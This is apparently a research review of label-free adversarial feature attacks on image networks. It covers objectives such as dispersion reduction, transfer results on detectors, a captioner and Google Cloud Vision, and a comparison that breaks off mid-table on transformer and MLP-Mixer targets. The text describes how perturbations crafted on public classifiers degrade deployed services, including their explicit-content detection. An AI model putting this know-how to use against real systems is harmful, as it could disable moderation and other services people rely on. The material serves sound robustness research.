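# Task-agnostic feature attacks against vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and robust models

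## What task-agnostic feature attacks are and what is in dispute

An adversarial example is an image carrying a small, deliberate change, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a neural network fail on it. The usual way to make one starts from a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a changed image x′ on which the classifier's loss L, the quantity that training pushed down, is as high as possible:

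maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition on the right is the perturbation budget, which limits the change in any pixel value to at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 16, about 6% of the range. The attacker searches by computing how the loss responds to each pixel, changing each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trimming any change that exceeds the budget, and repeating.

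All of this requires the network's weights. An attacker who lacks them can run the search on another network (the source model), typically a public classifier, and submit the resulting image to the network they want to attack (the target model). If the image still causes errors on the target, the attack has transferred.

Adversarial images made on one network often fail to fool another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, with a budget of 16. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the attacked images, but this was a white-box test, meaning that the source and target were the same network. VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer misclassified 7.5%.

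Researchers score attacks in two main ways. *FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) uses the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes. The attack success rate is strictly the share of originally correct images that the target gets wrong, but papers differ on whether to count only originally correct images. The formula in Wang and colleagues' review counts every misclassified image in the attacked set. Their adversarially trained target shows a success rate of about 40% under even the weakest attacks, but it would probably have misclassified most of those images without an attack.

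Unlike the attack above, a task-agnostic feature attack uses no label or classification loss. Instead, it tries to disrupt a network's activations, or features, which are the intermediate numbers each layer computes between the pixels and the final answer. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* that this should work on other tasks too. Engineers commonly build object detectors and segmentation systems on top of a pretrained classifier, called the backbone, which extracts the features, so damaging those features should harm everything built on them. Naseer and colleagues hypothesised that such examples are "ideally suited to fool any deep network", and the dispute is over whether that holds for every network.

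### The kinds of target

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the results form a grid of numbers that is one channel of a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers while the grid shrinks, so a number deep in the network depends on a large region of the image. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a hierarchy, with primitive features in the first layers and high-level features in the last. Even before training, the design favours local patterns and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This preference is the network's inductive bias.

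A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each token information from all the others, in proportions the network computes from the tokens themselves. Attention lets the first layer combine information from opposite corners of the image, which a convolutional network can do only after many layers. Many vision transformers add one extra token, the class token, and the final layer computes its answer from it.

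The MLP-Mixer also starts from patches but has no attention. It alternates two small fully connected networks. One mixes the values of a single channel across all the patches, using fixed weights learned in training. The other mixes the channels within a single patch. The design doesn't specify which patches are neighbours, so the Mixer has to learn this from data, whereas a convolutional network has it built in. Mixers and transformers still apply some of their weights identically to every patch, much as a convolutional filter does across an image.

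Adversarial training changes the target's weights. The developer generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy drops from 76% to 64% after training against a budget of only 2. They also point out that using a robust classifier in a detector requires further training of the whole system with the detector's own loss.

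Purification cleans the image before it reaches the target model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The cleaning step can be crude, such as JPEG compression or random resizing, or it can use a trained denoiser or a generative model. Naseer and colleagues trained their own purification network, the neural representation purifier, to undo one of the feature attacks described next.

### Three objectives that need no label

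Write Fₖ(x) for the activations at layer k of the source model. The attack that Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2018 pushes these activations as far as possible from their clean values:

maximise ‖Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

They chose the layer conv3.3 of VGG-16, the third convolution in the network's third block. The distance is zero at the clean image, which leaves the search without a direction, so the attack begins by adding random noise. Attacking several layers at once took more computation but was not much more successful. They reported that Inception and ResNet networks did not offer enough distortion within the budget for this kind of attack. In 2020 the same group used the method again under the name self-supervised perturbation. They suggested that a middle layer works best because the first layers of VGG carry only low-level features, while the deepest are too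 specific to the labels.

Their evidence that feature distance matters for transfer is suggestive but limited. They ran two label-based attacks on Inception-v3 and tested the results on Inception-v4, a closely related network that is also convolutional. With more iterations, the attack without momentum distorted the features less and transferred less. The attack with momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, maintained its distortion.

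Dispersion reduction, from Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, flattens the features instead:

minimise Std(Fₖ(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Std is the standard deviation of the numbers in the feature map. The idea comes from image contrast. Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes the objects in it hard to tell apart, and lowering the "contrast" of an internal map was presumed to do the same to whatever the later layers compute from it. The formula does not use the clean features. Here too the middle layers worked best. In the first layers the pixel budget limits how far the standard deviation can fall, and near the output it is already small.

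The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues works on every layer that applies a nonlinearity. At each position in a feature map it takes the average across channels for the clean image and sorts the activations into those above and those below it. The attack then shrinks the first group and enlarges the second:

minimise Σᵢ [ log ‖Aᵢ(x′)‖₂ − log ‖Bᵢ(x′)‖₂ ] subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Aᵢ(x′) collects the attacked image's activations in the above-average group at layer i, and Bᵢ(x′) collects those in the below-average group. The reasoning is that high activations should support whatever the network currently predicts, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation. Although this reasoning refers to a prediction, the attack counts as task-agnostic because no label or class score enters the computation.

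Ganeshan and colleagues also reconstructed images from the deep features of attacked pictures. The reconstructions still looked very much like the originals after a standard label-based attack, even though the network had changed its answer, but not after their own attack. On ResNet-152, the cosine distance between clean and attacked features just before the final layer was 0.81 for their attack and between 0.37 and 0.60 for three label-based attacks, all with a budget of 8. The gap was much smaller on Inception-v3, where the distance was 0.55 for their attack and between 0.41 and 0.51 for the others. These white-box measurements explain why a captioner might survive a label-based attack on the network that supplies its features, but they don't establish what happens on a different network.

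### A worked example

In an invented example, a layer outputs four numbers, a = (9, 3, 3, 1), and a classifier computes two scores from them. The cat score is the first number minus the fourth, or 8. The dog score is the second plus the third, or 6, so the classifier predicts "cat".

The four numbers have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The quickest way to lower the standard deviation is to move each number towards the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean. Going halfway gives (6.5, 3.5, 3.5, 2.5). The cat score falls to 4 and the dog score rises to 7, so the answer changes from cat to dog, although the attacker never used either score.

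Lu and colleagues give the general reason. For an output that weights the features by w, a small step of dispersion reduction changes the output in proportion to

−Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

The cat weights (1, 0, 0, −1) are high where the features are high, so their covariance with a is positive and the cat score drops. The dog weights (0, 1, 1, 0) have a negative covariance with a, so the dog score rises. An output that is large because its weights covary positively with the features will therefore fall, whether it is used to classify an animal or to help place a box around it.

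The distance objective is less selective about how the vector changes. The dispersion step moved the vector by exactly 3, so it is fair to compare it with other moves of that length.

| Features | Distance from clean | Standard deviation | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (9, 3, 3, 1) | 0 | 3.0 | 8 | 6 |
| Dispersion halved: (6.5, 3.5, 3.5, 2.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| First number lowered: (6, 3, 3, 1) | 3 | 1.8 | 5 | 6 |
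| First number raised: (12, 3, 3, 1) | 3 | 4.3 | 11 | 6 |
| Middle numbers moved apart: (9, 5.1, 0.9, 1) | about 3 | 3.3 | 8 | 6 |

The last three rows score equally well on the distance objective. One flips the answer, one increases the classifier's confidence in "cat", and one changes no score at all. In practice the attacker cannot set features directly and must find pixel changes that produce them, so the direction of the feature change depends on what the source network's earlier layers amplify. The Feature Disruptive Attack would behave more like dispersion reduction here. If the four numbers are four channels at one position, it weakens the 9 and strengthens the other three.

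Dispersion reduction also leaves some outputs unchanged. For example, an output that adds up all four features equals 16 before and after the attack. The more serious limitation is that the covariance argument covers only the source network's features and outputs computed from them. It does not show that flattening the features of VGG-16 flattens those of a different network. For that, Lu and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that vision models extract much the same simple features in their first few layers, whatever the task.

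### Feature attacks that do need a label

A second family of attacks also works on intermediate layers but uses a label or a classification loss to guide the attack. This report calls them label-guided feature attacks, though the literature often groups the two families together.

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues uses the label indirectly, by starting from an adversarial example produced by an ordinary label-based attack. It measures how that example shifted the features at a chosen layer, then enlarges the shift while roughly keeping its direction. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which uses the label to weight the features. The attacker makes many copies of the image with random pixels dropped, computes for each copy how the true label's score responds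 to every feature, and averages the results into a weight map Δ. The attack then minimises the sum of Δ times the attacked features, which suppresses features that supported the correct class and strengthens those that opposed it.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) refines those weights. Its Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) estimates how much each neuron contributes to the classifier's output by averaging gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. An earlier method, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations, is a borderline case. It maximises feature distance much like the method of Naseer and colleagues, but its full loss also contains a cross-entropy term, so it needs labels and belongs with this group.

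In the toy example, a label-guided attacker who knows the cat weights would use the whole distance of 3 to change only the first and fourth numbers, giving roughly (6.9, 3, 3, 3.1). The cat score drops to about 3.8, slightly lower than under dispersion reduction. The second and third numbers don't change, so any output that depends only on them stays the same, whatever the task.

With VGG-16 as the source model and Inception-v3 as the target, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 73.6% for the feature-distance attack, 76.1% for the Feature Disruptive Attack and 95.7% for their own attack, FIA. They had an interest in the outcome, but the gap is large, and the objection to distorting every feature is reasonable, because some features in a middle layer count against the correct class and the attack destroys those too.

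This matters because many of the published results on transformers concern label-guided attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has four vision transformers among its targets. Its 17 untargeted attacks with modified objectives include ILA, FIA and NAA, but none of the three label-free methods. Such results are only indirect evidence about label-free attacks. If FIA transfers to a transformer, the source and target architectures share some features that matter for the class, but a label-free attack might not find them. If FIA fails, that is better evidence that label-free attacks would fail too, since FIA is usually the stronger method, but even this inference is loose for attacks that distort different features.

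### Two rival predictions

Researchers have shown that label-free attacks can transfer from classification to other tasks, but the detectors and segmenters that Lu and colleagues tested all had convolutional backbones (ResNets, a DarkNet and a MobileNet). Two explanations fit these results equally well.

On one account, the attack transfers because convolutional networks are biased towards similar local patterns and so learn similar early features. For this purpose, a detector with a ResNet backbone is a convolutional classifier with different output layers. Transfer should then collapse when the backbone is not convolutional, whatever the task. An adversarial image computed on VGG-16 should have little effect on a transformer, even if the transformer is also an ImageNet classifier.

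The other account takes the claim about "any deep network" literally. It holds that every competent vision model has to represent the edges, textures and object parts in an image, so an attack that ruins these features should work across architectures. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) provides a little direct support. It compares the early layers of a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the same images and finds that they often respond to partly overlapping regions of the object. But the comparison averages over channels, which preserves where each network responds and discards what it responds to. Two networks can both respond strongly to a dog's ear and still have quite different features there.

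To separate the accounts, an experimenter has to change the backbone while holding the task fixed. Some recent work described as "task-agnostic" mainly changes the task, which cannot distinguish the two predictions if the backbone stays the same. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) computes its attack on a vision transformer by minimising the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. In its basic set-up, a classifier and a segmenter share that same frozen transformer, so the attack crosses tasks without having to transfer to another network. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) targets the transformer's attention instead and reports damage on five tasks, from classification to depth estimation.

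A low success rate on a transformer means little without a convolutional target and a random-noise control at the same budget. In the opening example, the ordinary attack's success rate already fell from 36.5% on VGG-16 to 7.5% on the transformer. An attack that still works on a transformer is also ambiguous evidence, because most of these classifiers learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and shared training data could produce shared features that a model trained on something else would not need.

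An adversarially trained ResNet is a robust model with the same convolutional structure as an ordinary ResNet, so if an attack fails against it, architecture cannot be the reason. More likely, the training has changed which features the network relies on. Purifying the input changes neither the architecture nor the features of the model behind the purifier. If purification stops an attack, the perturbation was fragile, but this does not show whether the source and target models share the features it targeted.

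## Demonstrations on other vision tasks

Most of the evidence that label-free feature attacks transfer from classification to other tasks comes from Lu and colleagues' dispersion reduction experiments. They attacked object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object, and segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Because a model's output on either task can be partly right, they report its score on a standard metric after the attack, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

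Both scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a predicted region shares with the true region, divided by the total area the two cover. If a detector draws a 100-by-100-pixel box 20 pixels too far to the right, the predicted and true boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection typically counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5.

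To score a detector on one class, the evaluator ranks its boxes from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall grows, and its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Missed objects, misplaced boxes, wrong labels and confident false alarms all lower mAP. For segmentation, the evaluator computes the IoU between the pixels the model assigned to each class and the pixels that truly belong to it, then averages over classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

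### Dispersion reduction against detectors and segmenters

Lu and colleagues computed their perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, by making the activations of one middle layer in each more uniform. They limited the perturbations to a size of 16 and took 100 steps of size 4. The main tests used 1,000 images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC, two datasets of everyday photographs with annotated objects.

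The comparison attacks were PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM. All four raise the source classifier's loss, so they need a label. PGD is the basic iterative attack, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to it. DIM also transforms the image at random during the search. TI-DIM adds gradient smoothing to DIM, which approximates averaging the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image.

On average across sources and datasets, dispersion reduction lowered the detectors' mAP to 12.8, compared with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best of the four baselines. It lowered the segmenters' mIoU to 20.0, compared with 25.9 for DIM. It gave the lowest score in 36 of 42 comparisons. In their introduction, Lu and colleagues claim 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best baseline, but these averages are 23% lower for both.

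Even that figure overstates the advantage, because the 16.7 mAP and 25.9 mIoU are averages over two runs of each baseline. Lu and colleagues ran each baseline first with its usual settings (20 steps of size 1, or 1.6 for TI-DIM) and then with the same 100 steps of size 4 as their own attack. With the matched settings alone, TI-DIM leaves 14.7 mAP and DIM leaves 23.3 mIoU, so the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2 in detection and from 5.9 to 3.3 in segmentation.

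The settings can also be matched the other way, because the supplement by Lu and colleagues includes dispersion reduction with only 20 steps of size 1. On COCO images, this lowers the average mAP of the four detectors to 10.9, compared with 14.6 for TI-DIM after the same number of steps. After 100 steps of size 4, the averages are 9.7 and 11.4. Dispersion reduction therefore does most of its damage early, and TI-DIM, which relies on labels, needs a longer run to narrow the gap. An attacker can easily run the extra steps, since the search uses their own copy of the source model.

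With matched settings, dispersion reduction's remaining lead in detection comes from four of the five detectors. It lowers their average mAP to 7.9, compared with 10.8 for TI-DIM. On the fifth, YOLOv3, TI-DIM does better, lowering mAP to 30.2, compared with 32.3 for dispersion reduction. All five detection comparisons that dispersion reduction lost were on YOLOv3.

The baseline attack TI-DIM is designed only to make a classifier predict the wrong class, yet when computed on ResNet-152 it reduces the detector Faster R-CNN to 5.0 mAP on COCO. A label-free objective helps an attack transfer from classification to detection, but it isn't necessary. The classifiers and detectors in these tests must have much in common that an attack can exploit, whether it targets the features or the final prediction.

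### How much of the clean score is lost

Lu and colleagues report no scores on clean COCO or VOC images. Published scores for the same detectors are a poor substitute, because the attacked images were only 224 by 224 pixels (299 by 299 for Inception-v3), and detection is harder on small images even without an attack. Lu and colleagues also didn't run a random-noise control.

Their ImageNet results partly solve this problem. Most ImageNet photographs lack the annotations needed for these tasks, so Lu and colleagues treated each model's output on the clean image as the correct answer. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score 100. On 5,000 images, dispersion reduction lowered the average score to 7.4 for detection and 16.9 for segmentation. The detectors' outputs on attacked images thus had little in common with their outputs on clean ones.

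Naseer and colleagues reported clean-image baselines for the earlier feature-distance attack, which pushes activations away from their clean values. They computed the attack on VGG-16 and tested it on RetinaNet, a detector, using the COCO validation set. RetinaNet's mAP fell from 53.8 to 22.8 with a budget of 8, and to 5.2 with a budget of 16. On SegNet-Basic, a segmenter for driving scenes, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 79.7% to 52.5% and 32.6% at the same budgets. They reported no label-based attack on either model, so these results don't show whether the label-free objective was responsible for the damage.

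The budget also matters for dispersion reduction. With VGG-16 as the source and 20 steps of size 1, the attack reduces YOLOv3 to 21.2 mAP on COCO under a budget of 16 and to 31.5 under a budget of 8. It reduces the segmenter DeepLabv3 to 20.8 and 34.4 mIoU under the same budgets. At the smaller budget, the best label-based attack leaves YOLOv3 at 34.7 mAP and DeepLabv3 at 38.7 mIoU, so dispersion reduction is still stronger on both models when both attacks use short runs.

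In one of two further experiments in the supplement, Lu and colleagues flattened features only inside a box half the height and half the width of the feature map, placed where activations were highest. They discarded all pixel changes outside the matching part of the image. With VGG-16 as the source model, this was almost as damaging as the full attack, leaving YOLOv3 with 21.6 mAP instead of 21.2 and Faster R-CNN with 3.2 instead of 2.9. Perturbing about a quarter of the image can evidently be enough if that quarter is where activations are highest. The restriction weakened the attack more with Inception-v3 as the source, raising Faster R-CNN's score from 10.5 to 15.5.

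In the other experiment, they attacked all three source networks together, which gave little or no improvement over the best single source. Faster R-CNN kept 2.5 mAP, slightly more than under the attack from ResNet-152 alone, and YOLOv3 kept 19.2, slightly less than the 19.8 under the attack from VGG-16 alone. The three sources probably cause much the same damage, since the combined attack should have been clearly stronger if each exposed a different weakness in the target. However, scores as low as Faster R-CNN's leave little room for improvement.

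### The backbones behind the results

For each target, the table lists the backbone, which is always convolutional, and the scores after 100 steps of dispersion reduction. The first score is on COCO, and the one in brackets is on ImageNet, relative to the clean output. Scores are mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the last two models.

| Target | Backbone | Source: VGG-16 | Source: Inception-v3 | Source: ResNet-152 |
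|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 19.8 (17.0) | 24.2 (21.1) | 22.7 (21.0) |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 5.3 (3.6) | 8.5 (8.6) | 6.8 (6.2) |
| SSD | MobileNetV2 | 3.9 (4.1) | 9.0 (9.4) | 4.7 (4.8) |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 2.5 (1.2) | 8.3 (4.5) | 2.3 (1.3) |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 3.2 (1.5) | 9.8 (5.3) | 3.0 (1.6) |
| DeepLabv3 | ResNet-101 | 17.2 (16.5) | 23.2 (19.7) | 22.7 (20.5) |
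| FCN | ResNet-101 | 12.9 (12.4) | 17.1 (17.2) | 16.4 (15.3) |

Lu and colleagues also name a third segmenter, DeepLabv3Plus with a ResNet-101 backbone, but their results tables cover only two.

These figures allow a small test of whether the attacks transfer because the backbones are similar. If so, ResNet-152 should be a better source than VGG-16 against detectors built on ResNet-50, but not against YOLOv3. The comparison is fair because the attacked images from both sources are the same size. Inception-v3 is harder to compare because its images are larger, which may make objects easier to detect.

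The results give little support to the idea that an attack works better when its source model resembles the target's backbone. On COCO, ResNet-152 is slightly better than VGG-16 against Faster R-CNN (2.3 against 2.5) and Mask R-CNN (3.0 against 3.2), which both have ResNet-50 backbones, while VGG-16 is better against YOLOv3 (19.8 against 22.7). But a difference of 0.2 points that close to zero means very little, and it reverses on ImageNet images. VGG-16 is also clearly the better source against RetinaNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone too, and against the two segmenters, whose ResNet-101 backbones are close relatives of ResNet-152. DeepLabv3, for example, keeps 17.2 mIoU under the attack from VGG-16 and 22.7 under the attack from ResNet-152.

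Similarity between two convolutional architectures therefore predicts little about how well the attack transfers between them. This is consistent with the broader idea that all convolutional networks share features, and arguably supports it. VGG-16 lacks the shortcut connections that define ResNets, yet perturbations computed on it damage ResNet-based models about as much as those computed on ResNet-152, or more. The attack must disrupt something common to quite different convolutional designs. Other kinds of networks might share it, but results on these targets cannot show whether they do.

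YOLOv3 keeps 17 to 21% of its clean performance on ImageNet, while Faster R-CNN keeps 1 to 5%, even though both are convolutional. Because convolutional detectors already differ this much, a transformer-based detector that kept 20% would not by itself be evidence that its architecture resists the attack.

### Inherited weights as another explanation

An attack might transfer from a classifier to a detector mainly because the networks have a common training history, with their shared use of convolution contributing little. A detector built on a pretrained ImageNet classifier starts with that classifier's weights, and its features may still resemble those of other ImageNet classifiers even after further training on images with annotated boxes.

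Naseer and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation for their own results, and added that fine-tuning does not protect a pretrained network. They named RetinaNet and SegNet as examples of networks pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another.

The training history of the targets in the dispersion reduction tests is less clear. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues list the data used for each model's final training, which was COCO for the five detectors and a subset of COCO with VOC's classes for the two segmenters. They do not state which weights the training started from. Most of the models probably started from ImageNet classifiers, as is common practice, but the paper does not confirm this for any of the seven.

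The targets in those tests cannot have inherited their weights from the source networks. None of them uses one of the three source networks as its backbone, and a ResNet-50 cannot hold VGG-16's weights because its structure is different. At most, source and target learned from the same photographs and the same thousand classes. If that is enough to produce shared features, the attack should also work on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. If convolution produces them, the attack should work on a convolutional detector trained from random weights on COCO alone. None of the experiments in this section includes a detector known to have been trained that way.

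An early comparison of layers gives a little indirect evidence. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reported the first version of the attack and tried a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of two source networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The middle layer worked best with VGG-16 against both detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv3, but the deep layer worked best with ResNet-152, leaving RetinaNet with 20.5 mAP and YOLOv3 with 38.5, compared with 29.5 and 41.6 for the middle layer.

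The success of deep features against detectors doesn't fit well with the hypothesis that the attack transfers through simple early features common to all vision models. Deep features are supposed to be specific to the source's task, so this success could mean that the detectors still carry features from an ImageNet classifier. In that case, the deep layer should have been at least as effective against other ImageNet classifiers, but the middle layer of ResNet-152 worked better against Inception-v3 and DenseNet, the two that Jia and colleagues tested. Neither explanation fits the results well, and the results come from a single comparison on each target.

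### The captioning test

Ganeshan and colleagues tested their Feature Disruptive Attack on Show-and-Tell, a system that writes a one-sentence description of an image. Show-and-Tell gets its image features from an Inception-v3 that began as an ImageNet classifier. The researchers computed their perturbations on the original Inception-v3, without using the captioner's weights or its language model. They used 10 steps and a perturbation budget of 8.

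The main score was CIDEr, which compares the words and short phrases in a generated caption with those in human-written captions of the same image, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. The captioner scored 103.21 on clean images. A label-based PGD attack on the same Inception-v3 reduced the score to 47.95, and two other label-based attacks had about the same effect. The Feature Disruptive Attack reduced it to 4.90. The captioner scored 2.84 on white noise, so the attacked images were hardly more informative to it than noise.

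Other measures show the same pattern when compared with their scores for white noise. SPICE, which checks whether a caption mentions the right objects, attributes and relations, fell from 18.07 to 2.04, compared with 9.60 for PGD and 1.00 for white noise. BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, fell only from 71.61 to 39.80, but white noise scores 37.60, presumably because almost any caption contains some of the same common words.

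This result is strong evidence that ruining a network's features harms a system that depends on them more than changing the classifier's answer does. The captioner kept half its score under an attack that reliably fools Inception-v3 as a classifier. The result is much weaker evidence of transfer, because the source network and the captioner's backbone have the same architecture and initial weights and differ only in fine-tuning. Ganeshan and colleagues call the test "gray-box" for this reason.

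In another version of the experiment, the attacker had the captioner's own weights. The captioner's backbone had been fine-tuned for 2 million steps, although with a small learning rate. With the fine-tuned weights, the Feature Disruptive Attack lowered the CIDEr score to 4.14, compared with 4.90 without them. Both figures are close to the noise score, which leaves little room for a difference, but the features that the attack exploits clearly survived the fine-tuning. The label-based PGD attack gained more from the captioner's weights and lowered the score to 31.70. An attack designed for captioners lowered it to 10.80.

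The captioning result shows that a product can inherit a vulnerability from the public classifier it started from. An attacker who knows which classifier that was can damage the product without seeing its final weights, and the same presumably holds for a fine-tuned transformer. The result is not evidence about captioners built on a different network. Ganeshan and colleagues also disrupted style transfer, in which a network repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, but their evidence there is a set of example images, and for the fast version they attacked the style transfer network itself.

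### The Google Cloud Vision test

The remaining demonstration targets a commercial service that is not known to share weights with the models used to compute the attack. In 2019, Jia and colleagues submitted perturbed images to four functions of Google Cloud Vision, which named an image's main content, located objects, flagged explicit material and read text. Lu and colleagues included the same results in their paper the next year. The attackers computed the perturbations on VGG-16 or ResNet-152 with a budget of 16, without querying the service to tune them.

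The experiment used only 100 images from each dataset because Google charged for queries. The service's output on each clean image served as the correct answer, so an attacked image that left the output unchanged would score 100 on every measure.

| Measure | VGG-16: dispersion reduction | VGG-16: DIM | VGG-16: MI-FGSM | ResNet-152: dispersion reduction | ResNet-152: DIM | ResNet-152: MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
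| Labels | 23% | 39% | 41% | 25% | 49% | 37% |
| Objects (mAP) | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| Explicit content | 35% | 57% | 62% | 31% | 60% | 61% |
| Text location (AP) | 20.9 | 29.9 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Words read | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

Dispersion reduction was the strongest attack on every measure except text location with ResNet-152 as the source model, where DIM was ahead by 0.4. With VGG-16 as the source, the service's top label stayed the same for 23% of images under dispersion reduction, compared with 39% and 41% under the label-based attacks. With 100 images, the margin of error is about 8 points for the first figure and 10 for the others, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

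However, the label-based attacks again ran for only 20 steps, which may explain some of the difference. Jia and colleagues also did not include TI-DIM, the strongest baseline in the later detection tests. Longer runs closed about half of the gap on the open detectors, but the cloud tests did not include longer runs.

The label score also counts any change in the top label as an error, even if the new label is correct but vaguer. In one example from Lu and colleagues, an image's label changes from "Barn Owl" to "Vertebrate", and in another the detected object changes from "Turtle" to "Animal". This is less of a problem for explicit-content detection, because the service either flags a pornographic image as likely adult material or doesn't. It still flagged 35% of these images under dispersion reduction attacks crafted on VGG-16 and 31% under those crafted on ResNet-152.

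The text results are the most interesting for the claim that the attack is task-agnostic, since reading words has little to do with classifying ImageNet photographs. The service read only 4.1% of words correctly after dispersion reduction on VGG-16, but the label-based attacks also cut this to about 16%. Letters in a photograph are often small, so random noise with the same budget might have done considerable damage too, but Jia and colleagues did not test it.

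The experiment is a convincing practical warning that someone with a public classifier and no knowledge of Google's models could make a deployed service fail at several tasks at once. According to Jia and colleagues, Google trained these models on its own data, so they are less likely than the open detectors to share an ImageNet history with the classifier, though Google could still have started from ImageNet weights.

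The 2019 results from Google's service provide almost no evidence about architecture, because nobody outside Google knew which networks the service used or whether its four functions shared a backbone. The networks were very probably convolutional, since vision transformers only became competitive in image classification from late 2020. Google can also replace the models at any time, so the 2019 scores can't be used to predict how the service would respond to the same images today.

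## Controlled tests from convolutional sources to transformers and MLP-Mixers

The cross-task demonstrations varied the target's task, but every target backbone that was known was convolutional. The complementary experiment computes attacked images on one convolutional classifier, with one attack and one budget, and tests the same images on ImageNet classifiers with many architectures. Only the target model changes, so any difference in success must come from it. This isolates the effect of architecture much better than the detection and captioning tests do, but it doesn't show how the same attack would affect a transformer-based detector or captioner.

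These tests also isolate the effect of architecture imperfectly, because researchers download published classifiers instead of training matched pairs. The classifiers therefore also differ in training data, training recipe, size and accuracy. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) concede in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* that ruling out all these factors is nearly impossible with public models.

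### One ResNet-50 against thirteen targets

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, report success rates for each target. They computed their attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 and 100 steps, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Seven of the thirteen targets are conventional convolutional networks (CNNs): a second ResNet-50 with different weights, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, WRN-101, Inception-v3, RepVGG-B1 and VGG-19.

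Four of the six targets are vision transformers. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in training, while Swin-B computes attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer. The other two targets are Mixer-B, which is an MLP-Mixer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 that uses design principles from vision transformers.

All five attacks compared here need the correct label. I-FGSM is the basic iterative attack on the classifier's loss. DI²-FGSM adds random resizing and padding to it, and since it has no feature loss, it makes a useful control. NAA is one of the label-guided feature attacks from the opening section, and ILA++ is a successor to another of them, ILA. The fifth attack, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), is the group's own. It splits the source network into early layers h and later layers g, then solves

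maximise L(g(h(x) + (h(x′) − h(x))/γ), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

ILPD divides the change in the features by γ before passing it to the later layers. Of the values tested on ImageNet, γ = 10 worked best. With that setting, the search has to find a change that would raise the loss even at a tenth of its real size. ILPD is a label-guided feature attack because its formula uses the label y and the classification loss L.

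The table gives success rates in percent. The averages are calculated from the published figures, and the last column is the transformer average divided by the CNN average.

| Attack | Seven CNNs, average | ConvNeXt-B | Mixer-B | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B | BEiT-B | Four transformers, average | Transformers relative to CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 12% |
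| DI²-FGSM | 72.6 | 29.8 | 18.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 18% |
| NAA | 74.4 | 19.9 | 21.0 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 14% |
| ILA++ | 71.6 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 20% |
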